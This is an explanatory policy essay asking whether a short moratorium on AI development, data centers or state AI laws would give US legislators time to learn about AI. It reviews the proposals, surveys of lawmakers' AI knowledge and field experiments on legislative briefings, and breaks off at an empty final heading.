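# Can Legislators Learn Enough About AI During a Short Moratorium?

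## The argument that a moratorium gives lawmakers time to learn

A moratorium is a legal halt to an activity, for a stated period or until a stated condition is met. Legislatures have long used moratoria on technologies that alarmed or puzzled them, and since 2023 scientists, members of Congress, business groups and at least one governor have backed one on some part of artificial intelligence (AI). Their reasons include public safety, jobs, electricity bills and the expense of complying with many different state laws. Nearly all the campaigns also argue that lawmakers do not yet understand AI well enough to write good laws about it, and that a halt would give them time to learn.

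Whether a moratorium gives lawmakers time to learn depends on how legislatures learn. They do it through briefings, hearings, expert staff and offices that study technology for them, and some of these take much longer than others. This matters because every moratorium burdens someone. If lawmakers know little more at the end of one than at the start, they have only postponed an uninformed vote. If they could have learned as much without a halt, hiring some experts would have been less of a burden. The argument is most doubtful for a short moratorium, which here means one of two years or less. A US Congress lasts two years. Bills that have not passed by the end of it die, and every House seat comes up for election in that time.

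### Three kinds of AI moratorium

An AI development pause halts the training or release of AI systems above some level of capability. A data-center moratorium slows AI by halting permits for, or construction of, the large computing facilities where companies train and run those systems. A state-law moratorium is a federal bar on making or enforcing state AI laws for a set period, and it does not restrict the technology itself. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont behind the main data-center bill, opposed the state-law moratorium, whose backers generally want AI companies to build faster.

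Supporters have defended all three moratoriums as time for lawmakers to learn, but the conditions for learning would be very different in each. Under a development pause, the strongest models stay roughly as they are, so what a senator learns in the first month should still hold in the last. Under a state-law moratorium, companies keep releasing new models while Congress studies the old ones. In a February 2026 Senate speech (Congressional Record, 2026), Sanders cited an estimate from METR, a research group that tests AI systems, that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, AI would handle tasks 1.8 times as long after six months and about eleven times as long after two years. A data-center moratorium falls in between, since companies could keep improving models in the facilities they already run.

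Lawmakers also have less to observe if a technology stops developing. The Pelican Institute, a conservative think tank in Louisiana, defended the moratorium on state AI laws on roughly this ground. It argued that people need time to see what AI can and cannot do, and that a pause on regulation would reveal where, if anywhere, new laws are necessary. The argument has merit, but this approach means lawmakers would learn partly from harm that had already happened.

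### The proposals and their fate

The best-known call for a development pause is the March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its more than 1,000 signers, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not act quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. The signers wanted developers and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols while policymakers worked on regulation, so educating legislators was at most a side benefit. Six months is the only term of two years or less in any of the main American proposals.

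The state-law moratorium got much further. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year version into the tax and spending package that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explains that it would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws that single out AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Frazier and Thierer supported the moratorium and argued that ordinary consumer-protection and civil rights law would still have applied to AI on the same terms as to anything else. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union doubted this. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025), he noted that the drafters had joined the exceptions with an "and". A state law would therefore have to pass every test at once, including having the purpose of clearing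 the way for AI, and few civil rights laws would pass them all.

The House passed the package containing the moratorium by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Republican leaders were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that limits Senate debate and needs only a simple majority. This was a strange choice for a measure whose supporters said that Congress needed time to think. By the end of June the moratorium's Senate backers had cut its term to five years, but on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to strike it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cited that margin when House Republicans revived the idea that November.

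In November, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to attach a similar bar to the annual defense bill, StateScoop reported. That failed too. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to an unusual coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon, who all objected to blocking state rules without strong federal rules to replace them. President Trump then tried without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to challenge "onerous" state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify them. The Justice Department had the task force running by January 2026, but other key parts of the plan had stalled by May, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026).

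The most serious later attempt came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would bar state laws on the development of AI models for three years but leave alone state laws on their use. A year earlier, Trahan had attacked the ten-year version as "blanket immunity" for technology companies. Unlike that version, her own draft includes federal rules that would require large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In July, a bipartisan group in the House introduced the draft's provisions on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan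 AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not enacted a moratorium on state laws, and the proposed term had shrunk from ten years to five and then to three.

Bernie Sanders announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026 with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, who introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. The moratorium has no end date. The text published by Sanders's office, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would bar anyone from building or upgrading an AI data center until Congress passes laws that provide for federal approval of AI products before release, spread the economic gains to workers, and protect electricity customers and the environment. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. The Associated Press judged at the outset,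 in a report PBS News carried as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, and neither has passed it.

States and towns have been more willing to act. More than 100 localities had data-center moratoria by March 2026, according to Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). New York adopted its own later that year. In the November elections, voters approved 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centers, Giella reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). Giella adds that several state and local governments had paused approvals to gather information about the facilities.

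Sanders went further in September 2026, when he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligent systems and pause development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for reviewing advanced models. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee that month. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

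### Time to learn, from left and right

Sanders made the learning argument most plainly in the February speech that prepared the way for his data-center bill. He told the Senate that Congress was "way, way behind" in understanding AI and that a halt to data-center construction would provide "time to figure out how to ensure AI is safe". *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), an article from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, favours a five-year bar on state laws because it would give Congress "enough time to study the technology". Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, signed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 and then backed the federal moratorium that would have suspended it. Sanders opposed that moratorium, but Polis's spokesman defended it in almost the same words Sanders used for his own, telling IAPP that the aim was "to give Congress a chance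 to figure this out".

Critics of the moratorium also come from both parties. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to keep her state's law protecting artists against AI imitations of their voices. Until Congress had passed a federal law, she said, "we can't call for a moratorium on these things." Brad Carson, a former Democratic representative who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said of the three-year version that states had protected families "even as Congress has stalled on creating guardrails." Both objected that Congress would do nothing with the time while people in the states went without protection, though neither denied that Congress had things to learn.

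The AEI article responds that federal lawmakers avoid hard decisions because they can point to the states and claim that the system is working. Without that excuse, it argues, they would face more pressure to legislate. This seems doubtful for a state-law moratorium. The companies that dislike state rules would already have what they wanted while it lasted, so the most powerful lobby in the debate would lose much of its reason to press for a federal law. In a passage reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that without a federal plan the country would get "the worst of both worlds", with the states unable to act and no national policy behind them.

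The reasoning works better for Sanders's data-center bill, because delay would hurt the companies and they would badly want Congress to finish. But they would want the moratorium to end, and they could lobby successfully for that without teaching lawmakers anything.

Sanders's data-center bill lists in advance the laws that Congress must pass, down to union jobs at new facilities, so the moratorium looks more like leverage for an answer he already has than time to work one out. The bill does order quarterly reports to Congress on data centers' water, energy, emissions, noise, financing and wages. Legislators could learn a good deal about data centers from these reports, but almost nothing about what AI models can do. His superintelligence bill creates an advisory board of AI experts, but the board would advise the new agency, so most of the learning would take place outside Congress.

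### The steps in the argument

Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The pause happens: lawmakers enact it, and it stops what they wanted to stop.
2. Lawmakers use the time to learn.
3. They learn quickly enough to finish before the pause ends.
4. What they learned is still valid, and the legislature still has it, when they vote.

All four have to hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 41 percent of the time. Those numbers are only an illustration, and 80 percent would be generous for the pause itself, since Congress has enacted none of the three kinds. Enacting a pause would not be enough, because companies could respond to an American data-center moratorium by building abroad. That is why Sanders's bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

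The period since the March 2023 letter is a rough test of whether lawmakers would use the time. Sanders called Congress far behind 35 months after the letter's publication, nearly six times as long as the pause its signers wanted. A supporter can reply, with some fairness, that nobody paused AI development in those months, so legislators were trying to learn about a technology that kept changing. But members of Congress were free to hold briefings and hire experts throughout, and if they did too little of that, something other than a lack of time was probably holding them back.

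What lawmakers learn can go out of date as the technology changes, which is mostly a problem for the state-law moratorium. Amodei wrote in 2025 that AI systems could fundamentally change the world within two years. If so, a law based on what lawmakers learned in the first month of a moratorium would be outdated by the last. Legislatures also lose knowledge when members lose elections, aides take other jobs and committees change hands, and a development pause would not prevent that turnover. Control of every committee in Congress passes to the other party in January 2027, a year and a half after senators struck the state-law moratorium from the tax package.

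These points don't settle whether an AI moratorium is a good idea. Someone who thinks advanced AI might kill large numbers of people can support a halt even if no legislator learns anything from it, and Sanders has said that he would "rather be safe than sorry". The learning argument matters most to people who are unsure about the danger and like a delay because it seems reversible and unlikely to do much harm.

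### What it means for a legislature to understand AI

Technical understanding here means a legislature's ability to judge claims about a technology and to foresee what a rule would do. The second ability is easy to underrate. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Legislators do not know what the bill bans unless they can determine, or find somebody who can, whether that definition covers models that companies were already selling in December 2026. Similarly, the drafters of Colorado's 2024 law defined AI so broadly that they had to exclude calculators and spellcheckers, except when such a tool plays a substantial part in an important decision.

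Members need to understand AI well enough to ask sensible questions and notice bad answers, which doesn't require expertise. Sanders told the Senate that he was no computer scientist and had failed physics in college, but that shouldn't disqualify him from voting on AI. Staff in members' offices and on committees need to understand more, because they draft the text and deal with lobbyists. They are also best placed to catch a definition of AI so broad that it covers spellcheckers.

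Support offices work for the whole legislature. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers members' questions and writes background reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, now also produces technology assessments, which are structured studies that inform lawmakers about a technology's likely effects and the policy options. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did that work full time from the 1970s until Congress ended its funding in 1995.

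A legislature can therefore be well informed even if most of its members are not, as long as those members ask people who are and believe their answers. It can also remain uninformed despite having a good report, if nobody reads the report before the vote.

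## What legislators know about AI now, and how that can be measured

There is no good measurement of how much any legislature understands about AI. Pollsters have asked lawmakers how well they think they understand it, whether they use it and what they want to do about it, but nobody seems to have tested their knowledge. If a moratorium is meant to give lawmakers time to learn, the lack of a baseline would make it hard to tell afterward whether they had.

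### Surveys of legislators and their staff

Britain comes closest to having a figure for how many legislators understand AI. In 2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed members of Parliament (MPs) for Appraise, a network that works on AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 23 percent felt they understood AI's implications for citizens and society, while 44 percent felt optimistic about AI. At least a fifth of the MPs surveyed were therefore optimistic about AI without feeling they understood its effects. According to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023), 108 MPs responded, a sixth of the House of Commons. So the 23 percent is about 25 people, and the figure for all MPs could easily have been anywhere from 16 to 30 percent. The survey is also out of date, since about half of the MPs elected in July 2024 were new.

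The American surveys are weaker. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of just under 2 percent. People who answer an email about AI policy probably know more about it than their colleagues. The questionnaire covered prior knowledge of AI, but the paper discusses only the results on opinions at length. For example, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, and 96 percent supported managing AI carefully, which few people would oppose. The survey also took place months before the release of ChatGPT.

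A newer poll covers only Ohio, where 40 state legislators answered six questions in March 2026. Most used AI in their legislative work, but 38 percent were undecided about whether government should use it more, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 7 percent of Democrats who wanted states to do the regulating would be one person.

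Federal surveys have larger samples, but their questions are less relevant to what legislators know about AI. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Penta Group surveyed 2,060 policymakers and senior staff, and 27 percent said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. The sample mixes Congress with the administration and federal agencies, and an official who consults a chatbot may end up better or worse informed. *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (Institute for Family Studies, February 2026) reports that 57 percent of congressional aides wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules. That figure is relevant to the fight over the state-law moratorium, but it measures a preference that an aide could hold without understanding AI at all. Comparable figures for other parliaments are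 hard to find.

### What members of Congress say about themselves

Several members of Congress have said that they or their colleagues lack knowledge or experience of AI. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat in the House, told Politico in 2026 that it was necessary to "dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress" in order to legislate meaningfully (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *I Want My OTA*, 2026). *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they had never or rarely used AI. One of them, Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said that she needed a "primer on AI". Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no" when asked about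 his own use.

These were conversations with reporters, so we can't use them to estimate what share of Congress avoids AI. The same reporters found members who use it daily, and one, Don Beyer of Virginia, who went back to school in his seventies for a master's degree in machine learning.

Members disagree about whether they need experience with AI to regulate it. Frank Pallone of New Jersey is the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which his party takes over in January 2027. He doesn't think he has ever used AI, and he compared it to heroin, which people can know needs regulating without taking it. The comparison is weaker than it looks because AI, unlike heroin, changes from year to year. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia said that the only AI he really knew was a tool that summarizes email chains and often gets them wrong. Someone with only that experience could badly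 underestimate what current systems can do, although Kaine also said that he had read a lot about the subject.

Bernie Sanders, who filmed himself questioning the chatbot Claude, told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that people can't understand the subject unless they "get a sense of what the technology is about". That seems right, but using a chatbot teaches someone roughly what it can do and very little about how a licensing or liability rule would affect the company that made it.

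Congress also restricts how its staff can use AI at work. In 2023 the Senate allowed chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. In 2026 the office that runs its computer systems approved Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for use with official Senate data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that in August Claude was still on the House's approved list but not the Senate's. Individual Senate offices can set stricter rules, and NOTUS found that some ban AI entirely.

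The limits on agents, software that carries out a whole task without a person directing each step, probably matter more. In spring 2026, Wilson wrote in *Keeping Pace*, a newsletter for congressional staff, that neither chamber had formally approved agents for internal use, though lobbyists and advocacy groups were already using them to follow legislation and contact Congress. Offices that handle constituents' private information have good reasons for caution, but an aide who follows the rules could spend months drafting a law on AI agents without ever having used one at work. A trainer from POPVOX Foundation, the nonprofit behind the newsletter, said in an interview published by AEI (2026) that some staff had never used AI tools at all.

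### What each measure misses

Self-ratings, like the one in the British survey, are easy to collect, but they measure confidence. Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* reported that 23 percent of MPs understood AI's implications, when the survey had found that 23 percent felt they did. The two groups could be quite different. Self-ratings might also fall during a successful moratorium, because a good briefing may show legislators how much more there is to know.

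A knowledge test would avoid that problem, but members of Congress have little reason to take one, and an opponent could use a low score against them. Questions about particular models would go out of date within months. A test would also have to include staff. The most useful version might be to give an office a draft definition of AI and a list of real products, and ask which products the definition covers. That is close to what drafters have to do, and the answers can be marked right or wrong.

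Legislators rarely take tests, so researchers can look for signs of learning in legislative work, such as references to research in the text of bills. These references were always an imperfect measure, since staff write the text and lobbyists often supply it, and chatbots have made them less reliable. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff are drafting legislation with Claude and ChatGPT, and that congressional lawyers spend longer fixing those bills than they would spend writing them. In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed a summary of an amendment to the annual defense bill that still contained the words "Claude responded". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, one House or Senate subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses and to help write the members' questions, so a sharp question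 at a hearing is poor evidence that the member understands the answer.

Attendance is easy to count, but it doesn't measure what people learned. In 2024, about 150 chiefs of staff attended a private meeting on AI that the House Administration Committee held with outside experts, which led to the first guidance on using AI in Congress. Two years later, most of the staff interviewed for the Inquirer's article said they didn't know the rules. They may have come from different offices, but if rules that apply to their daily work hadn't reached them, it would be optimistic to assume that information from a briefing on model training had reached them.

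Cosponsorship and votes record a lawmaker's position, which can change without the lawmaker understanding any more than before. In 2019 Idaho became the first state to legislate on the use of algorithms that estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that these tools were free of bias. It narrowly passed a House committee, where opponents disputed that there was any racial bias to fix and witnesses disagreed about whether such proof was feasible. The sponsor then dropped the requirement but kept a rule that the public could inspect how the tools worked. As Jacobson and colleagues recount, the legislature passed that version unanimously.

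The votes of Idaho's legislators could suggest that they learned more in a few weeks than they did. Some did learn something, since testimony about a lawsuit over the state's own use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance program, won the interest of earlier opponents. But the larger change was in the bill, which no longer required them to settle the hard question. A field experiment that briefs a random selection of offices can show that the briefing caused a change, but the researcher still has to choose a good measure of learning.

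### Information and the ability to judge it

Rush Holt, a physicist who represented New Jersey in the House, told the House Science Committee in July 2006 that Congress had enough information but lacked the ability "to gauge the validity, credibility, and usefulness" of the advice that arrived every day. He wanted to bring back something like the Office of Technology Assessment. The American Institute of Physics's account of the hearing, *Is Congress Getting the S&T Analysis It Needs?* (2006), reports that Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, wanted the two sides of a scientific dispute to debate in front of members. Al Teich of the American Association for the Advancement of Science replied that the many competing sources were part of the problem. Teich's argument was stronger, because a debate between experts mostly helps people who can already tell a good argument in that field from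 a bad one.

Sherwood Boehlert, the committee's Republican chair, said that in many cases Congress already had sound analysis but lacked the political will to act on it. If the same is true of AI, lawmakers don't need the extra time a moratorium would give them.

Holt's diagnosis still holds. Chatbots have made information on almost any subject nearly free, and Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama asks ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives. He said that it was like talking to an expert, though "you don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct". A good model can help an aide check a lobbyist's claim, which is close to what Holt wanted, but on AI policy the model is made by the companies that Congress is trying to regulate. Meanwhile, Congress has fewer people whose job is to judge such claims. Noveck (2025) told a House panel that committee staffs are about 40 percent smaller than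 in 1980. In-house expertise at CRS, GAO and the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, has shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s.

Holt had been making his case since at least 2001, when the House debated human cloning. Louise Slaughter, a New York Democrat, told her colleagues that they should not be debating it: "We simply do not know enough." Peter Deutsch, a Florida Democrat, said that in his nine years in the House its members had never collectively known so little about an issue. Agres reports in *Informing Congress* that Holt, who had a bill to revive the OTA, saw the episode as evidence that Congress needed better scientific advice. The House still passed a ban by 265 votes to 162.

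Members may also plead ignorance as a tactic, since those who expect to lose a vote have a reason to say that the House isn't ready to hold it. It is also doubtful that more study would have changed much. The ban covered cloning embryos for research as well as cloning to produce a child. Scientists could have told members how likely that research was to lead to treatments, but they had no special authority on whether it is acceptable to create and destroy human embryos to find out, and that question probably decided the vote for many members.

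### Questions that knowledge can and can't settle

AI bills combine the two kinds of question in much the same way, often within a single sentence. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a draft that AI companies' lobbyists were circulating in 2026. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Engineers have no special insight into whether 50 is the right number. But whether any test before release could show that a risk was imminent is a technical question, and the answer may determine whether the government could ever use the power. A legislator who negotiated the 50 down to 20 but left the word "imminent" in the bill might therefore achieve almost nothing.

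The question that Idaho dropped was also partly technical and partly about values. Statisticians have several reasonable definitions of a fair risk score, and when rearrest rates differ between groups, a score generally can't satisfy all of them. Legislators need technical knowledge, or an adviser who has it, to learn this. They then still have to choose which kind of unfairness to accept, and more statistics can't settle that choice.

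A survey of state legislators by Jacobson and colleagues gives a rough idea of where values dominate views of AI. Among Democrats, 51 percent thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. The figures were 65 and 29 percent for autonomous weapons, and 28 and 31 percent for self-driving cars. The same people answered all three questions, so a difference in general knowledge of AI is unlikely to explain why the parties differed widely on policing and weapons but barely on cars. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive than Democrats of increasing the government's AI capacity and expertise.

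Much of the dispute over the state-law moratorium is about whether Washington or the states should make the rules, and two years of studying machine learning might not help a legislator decide that. An AI development pause depends more on technical facts, starting with whether anyone can measure the capability level at which it is supposed to apply.

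## What briefings and short courses change

Briefings are the quickest way to inform legislators, and they have better evidence behind them than any of the slower methods. Researchers can run field experiments on briefings, which would be very hard to do with a committee or a technology assessment office. These experiments show fairly clearly that legislators listen. It is harder to tell whether legislators understand more afterward, because the researchers mostly counted cosponsorships, phrases in bills and clicks on links.

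### One-on-one briefings on real bills

The most careful of these experiments took place in an unnamed American state legislature. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) worked as an intern for its Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group with no formal power over bills, and briefed 76 legislators one on one over about three weeks. For each legislator he drew four bills at random from a list of 16, which covered nearly all the veterans bills of that session. He explained the problem, the change in the law and the cost, and handed over a printed summary. One bill would have stopped military officer training courses from counting toward the credit-hour limit after which students lost a state scholarship, at a cost of a little over $200,000 a year.

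Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills that Zelizer had briefed them on and 8.1 percent of the others. After he adjusted for differences between bills and between legislators, the gap was 5 percentage points, or about 60 percent of the baseline. The 60 percent figure makes the effect sound bigger than it was, because Zelizer had to explain a bill about 20 times to gain one extra cosponsor. That is still a good result for a few weeks of an intern's time.

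Zelizer concludes that the briefings taught legislators something about what the bills would do, and did not just alert them to bills they had never heard of. The briefings' effect was about as large for bills that reached the floor, where every legislator would have come across them, as for bills that died in committee. His conclusion is probably right, though he did not test what legislators knew.

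One bill contained a drafting error that turned powerful lobbyists against it, and Zelizer pointed out the error in his briefings. Among legislators he had not briefed on the bill, 78 percent cosponsored it and 93 percent voted for it. Both figures were about 16 points lower among those he had briefed. He finds this reassuring, and it comes closer than any of the other experiments to measuring technical understanding. But the sponsor had corrected the error by the time of the floor vote, so some of the briefed legislators apparently withheld support over a problem that no longer existed. The estimate is rough because it depends on a single bill that Zelizer singled out afterward. If the estimate is right, a briefing can go out of date in a few weeks, even on veterans' benefits.

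The briefings also seem to have increased polarization. They had the most effect on legislators who already tended to cosponsor other bills by the same sponsor, and hardly any on legislators who rarely did. Information made it easier for legislators to follow their existing inclinations, and Zelizer suggests that the two sides had been closer together because they knew less. This result is less secure than the main one because it weakens when he measures legislators' earlier inclinations only from the previous session, which is the cleaner test.

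This legislature was about as favorable a setting for a briefing as possible. Members were part-time and had few staff, the bills were popular with both parties, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. The legislature had also recently closed its joint committee on veterans affairs. In the next session, the share of veterans bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5 percent to 4.7 percent, with no similar fall for other bills. That comparison is not an experiment, but the drop is larger than the gain from Zelizer's briefings, so the briefings may have replaced part of what the legislature lost by closing the committee. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change US senators' positions on the Affordable Care Act. For many members of Congress, AI is probably more like the Affordable Care Act than like scholarship rules.

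He repeated the experiment the following year with 81 legislators, and this time an advocate from a veterans' interest group gave some of the briefings. According to *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (Zelizer, 2018), the caucus staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by 4.4 points that year and the advocate's by 0.7. Both estimates have a margin of error of roughly seven points, so the advocate may have done as well as the staffer, and neither result is convincing by itself. Whether the gap is real matters because many of the people offering to explain AI to legislators work for an organization with a stake in the outcome.

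### How information spreads between legislators

Legislators in Zelizer's state mostly shared office suites with one or two colleagues they had chosen, so he could estimate how briefing one legislator affected an unbriefed officemate. Over the two years combined, a briefing raised a legislator's own cosponsorship by 4.5 points, and a briefing for the officemate raised it by 3.5. When both were briefed on the same bill, cosponsorship rose by 11.8 points, more than the two effects added together. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, sums this up as eight officemates persuaded for every ten legislators who changed their minds after reading a report. Since that is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, the true figure could be well above or below eight.

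Sessions in this legislature lasted about 14 weeks. Legislators received the reports between weeks five and eight and began to act on them around week eight or nine, and the effect grew until week 13. Their officemates followed from about week ten or twelve. A legislature can therefore absorb a modest amount of information on specific bills within about two months, so even a six-month moratorium would be long enough for that.

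Legislators looked to their officemates only when they had to vote. An officemate's briefing raised cosponsorship by 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor, but made almost no difference (0.3 points) for bills that failed in committee. If members of Congress behave the same way, a moratorium may not help them learn much, because it delays the vote that would prompt them to ask colleagues about AI. An expiry date might restore the pressure to learn, but mostly in the last few weeks.

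But a legislature may not need to brief everyone. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, an interview with Zelizer and the political scientist Christian Fong, Fong describes evidence from Congress that members follow a colleague's lead more once that colleague joins a committee that covers the subject. A few well-informed members could therefore influence many votes, though they would probably influence their own party most. Zelizer's experiment could not test whether information crossed party lines, because no legislator shared an office with a member of the other party.

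He tested that separately with a caucus of first-term legislators from both parties. Sixteen members submitted 45 bills, and the caucus staff randomly chose which ones their sponsors would present at its meetings. Only nine sponsors attended, which left 25 bills, nine of them chosen for discussion. Members of the other party cosponsored 3.9 percent of the undiscussed bills, and discussion raised that rate by 4.4 percentage points. Cosponsorship by the sponsor's own party didn't change. The effect seemed much larger among legislators from the other party who attended, whose cosponsorship rate was 10 percent without discussion and 38 percent with it.

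That last figure did not hold up in a larger sample. Zelizer later published a version with two years of data, which Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs (2023), in *Talking*, reanalyzed for the Institute for Replication. They put the gap for the same group at under seven points and agree with Zelizer that discussion increased cosponsorship. But discussion does not appear to have improved the bills. Those the caucus discussed were no more likely to pass and did not attract more amendments.

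A bill on child car seats shows what these discussions can miss. It would have required booster seats for children up to age twelve. A first-term Democrat presented it to the caucus and gained a Republican cosponsor, and it passed the state senate unanimously and the house with two-thirds in favor. Then conservative activists objected to the new rules for parents. The legislature recalled the bill from the governor's desk and killed it, with two-thirds of the house now opposed. Members had known what the bill did but not how some of their own voters would feel about it. A briefing from a neutral expert is unlikely to tell them that.

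### Months of contact with researchers

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, developed by a team at Pennsylvania State University, gives legislators' offices more than a single briefing. Its staff ask an office what it is working on, find researchers in that field, train them to advise without lobbying, and set up meetings. The researchers then answer questions, write short summaries and sometimes comment on draft bills. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten congressional offices made 79 requests during a 230-day pilot.

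A randomized trial followed in the Congress of 2019 and 2020. Offices that received the service were over 20 percent more likely than the others to introduce bills on children and families that referred to research evidence, and a trial author puts the increase at 23 percent in Social Science Space's *Connecting Legislators and Researchers Leads to Policies Based on Scientific Evidence* (2024). The offices did not introduce more bills overall. Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* reports that they were much less likely to introduce bills without any research language, so they seem to have changed the wording of bills they would have written anyway. In surveys, they also rated the value of scientific evidence about 7 percent higher.

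This is the best evidence that outside experts can change what Congress writes, but it doesn't establish that anyone in the offices learned much. Researchers in the program sometimes supplied legislative language, so a researcher might have written a bill's new reference to evidence. Good language would still improve the bill, but an office that gets it from a professor may be no more able to judge a lobbyist's language a year later. The people who built the program also ran the trial, although Scott and colleagues cite an independent study in which offices said they found the help useful and planned to keep working with researchers.

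A network that matches legislators with researchers also takes a long time to set up. *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* (Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024) describes a Texas version that invited 68 legislative offices in November 2019, fourteen months before the session it was preparing for. Twenty-one offices joined, and the project matched them with 45 researchers. The session lasted 140 days, in a legislature that typically receives 7,000 bills or more, and left little time for meetings or planning. The project has published only its starting surveys, so we don't know whether it changed anything, but its timetable suggests that a two-year AI moratorium that began without such a network could lose several months to recruiting people.

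During the COVID-19 pandemic, some of the same researchers tried a cheaper method, emailing research summaries to state legislators on health committees. Their trial, SCOPE (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*), randomly assigned 3,034 offices to receive the emails and 1,016 to a comparison group. The researchers sent each office in the first group up to 75 emails over about a year, one or two a week, and legislators could reply directly to the person who signed the message.

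Offices that received the emails published 24 percent more social media posts that used research language about COVID-19, which the researchers estimate at 789 extra posts. If every office received all 75 emails, that is one extra post for about every 290 emails. The emails are cheap to send, but the change per office is small. About 70 percent of legislators in the study published no such posts at all. The emailed group wrote 67 percent more posts that mentioned data or statistical methods, but far fewer that called for new research, perhaps because they thought the existing research was sufficient.

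The researchers searched posts for around 200 phrases, such as "evidence-based" and "data shows", and did not check whether the posts were accurate. A legislator's post that was badly wrong about vaccines would have counted as a success if it used one of these phrases. Counting references to research in bills has the same weakness. The emails may well have informed people, but a legislator can learn the vocabulary of a subject much faster than they can come to understand it.

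### An experiment on AI

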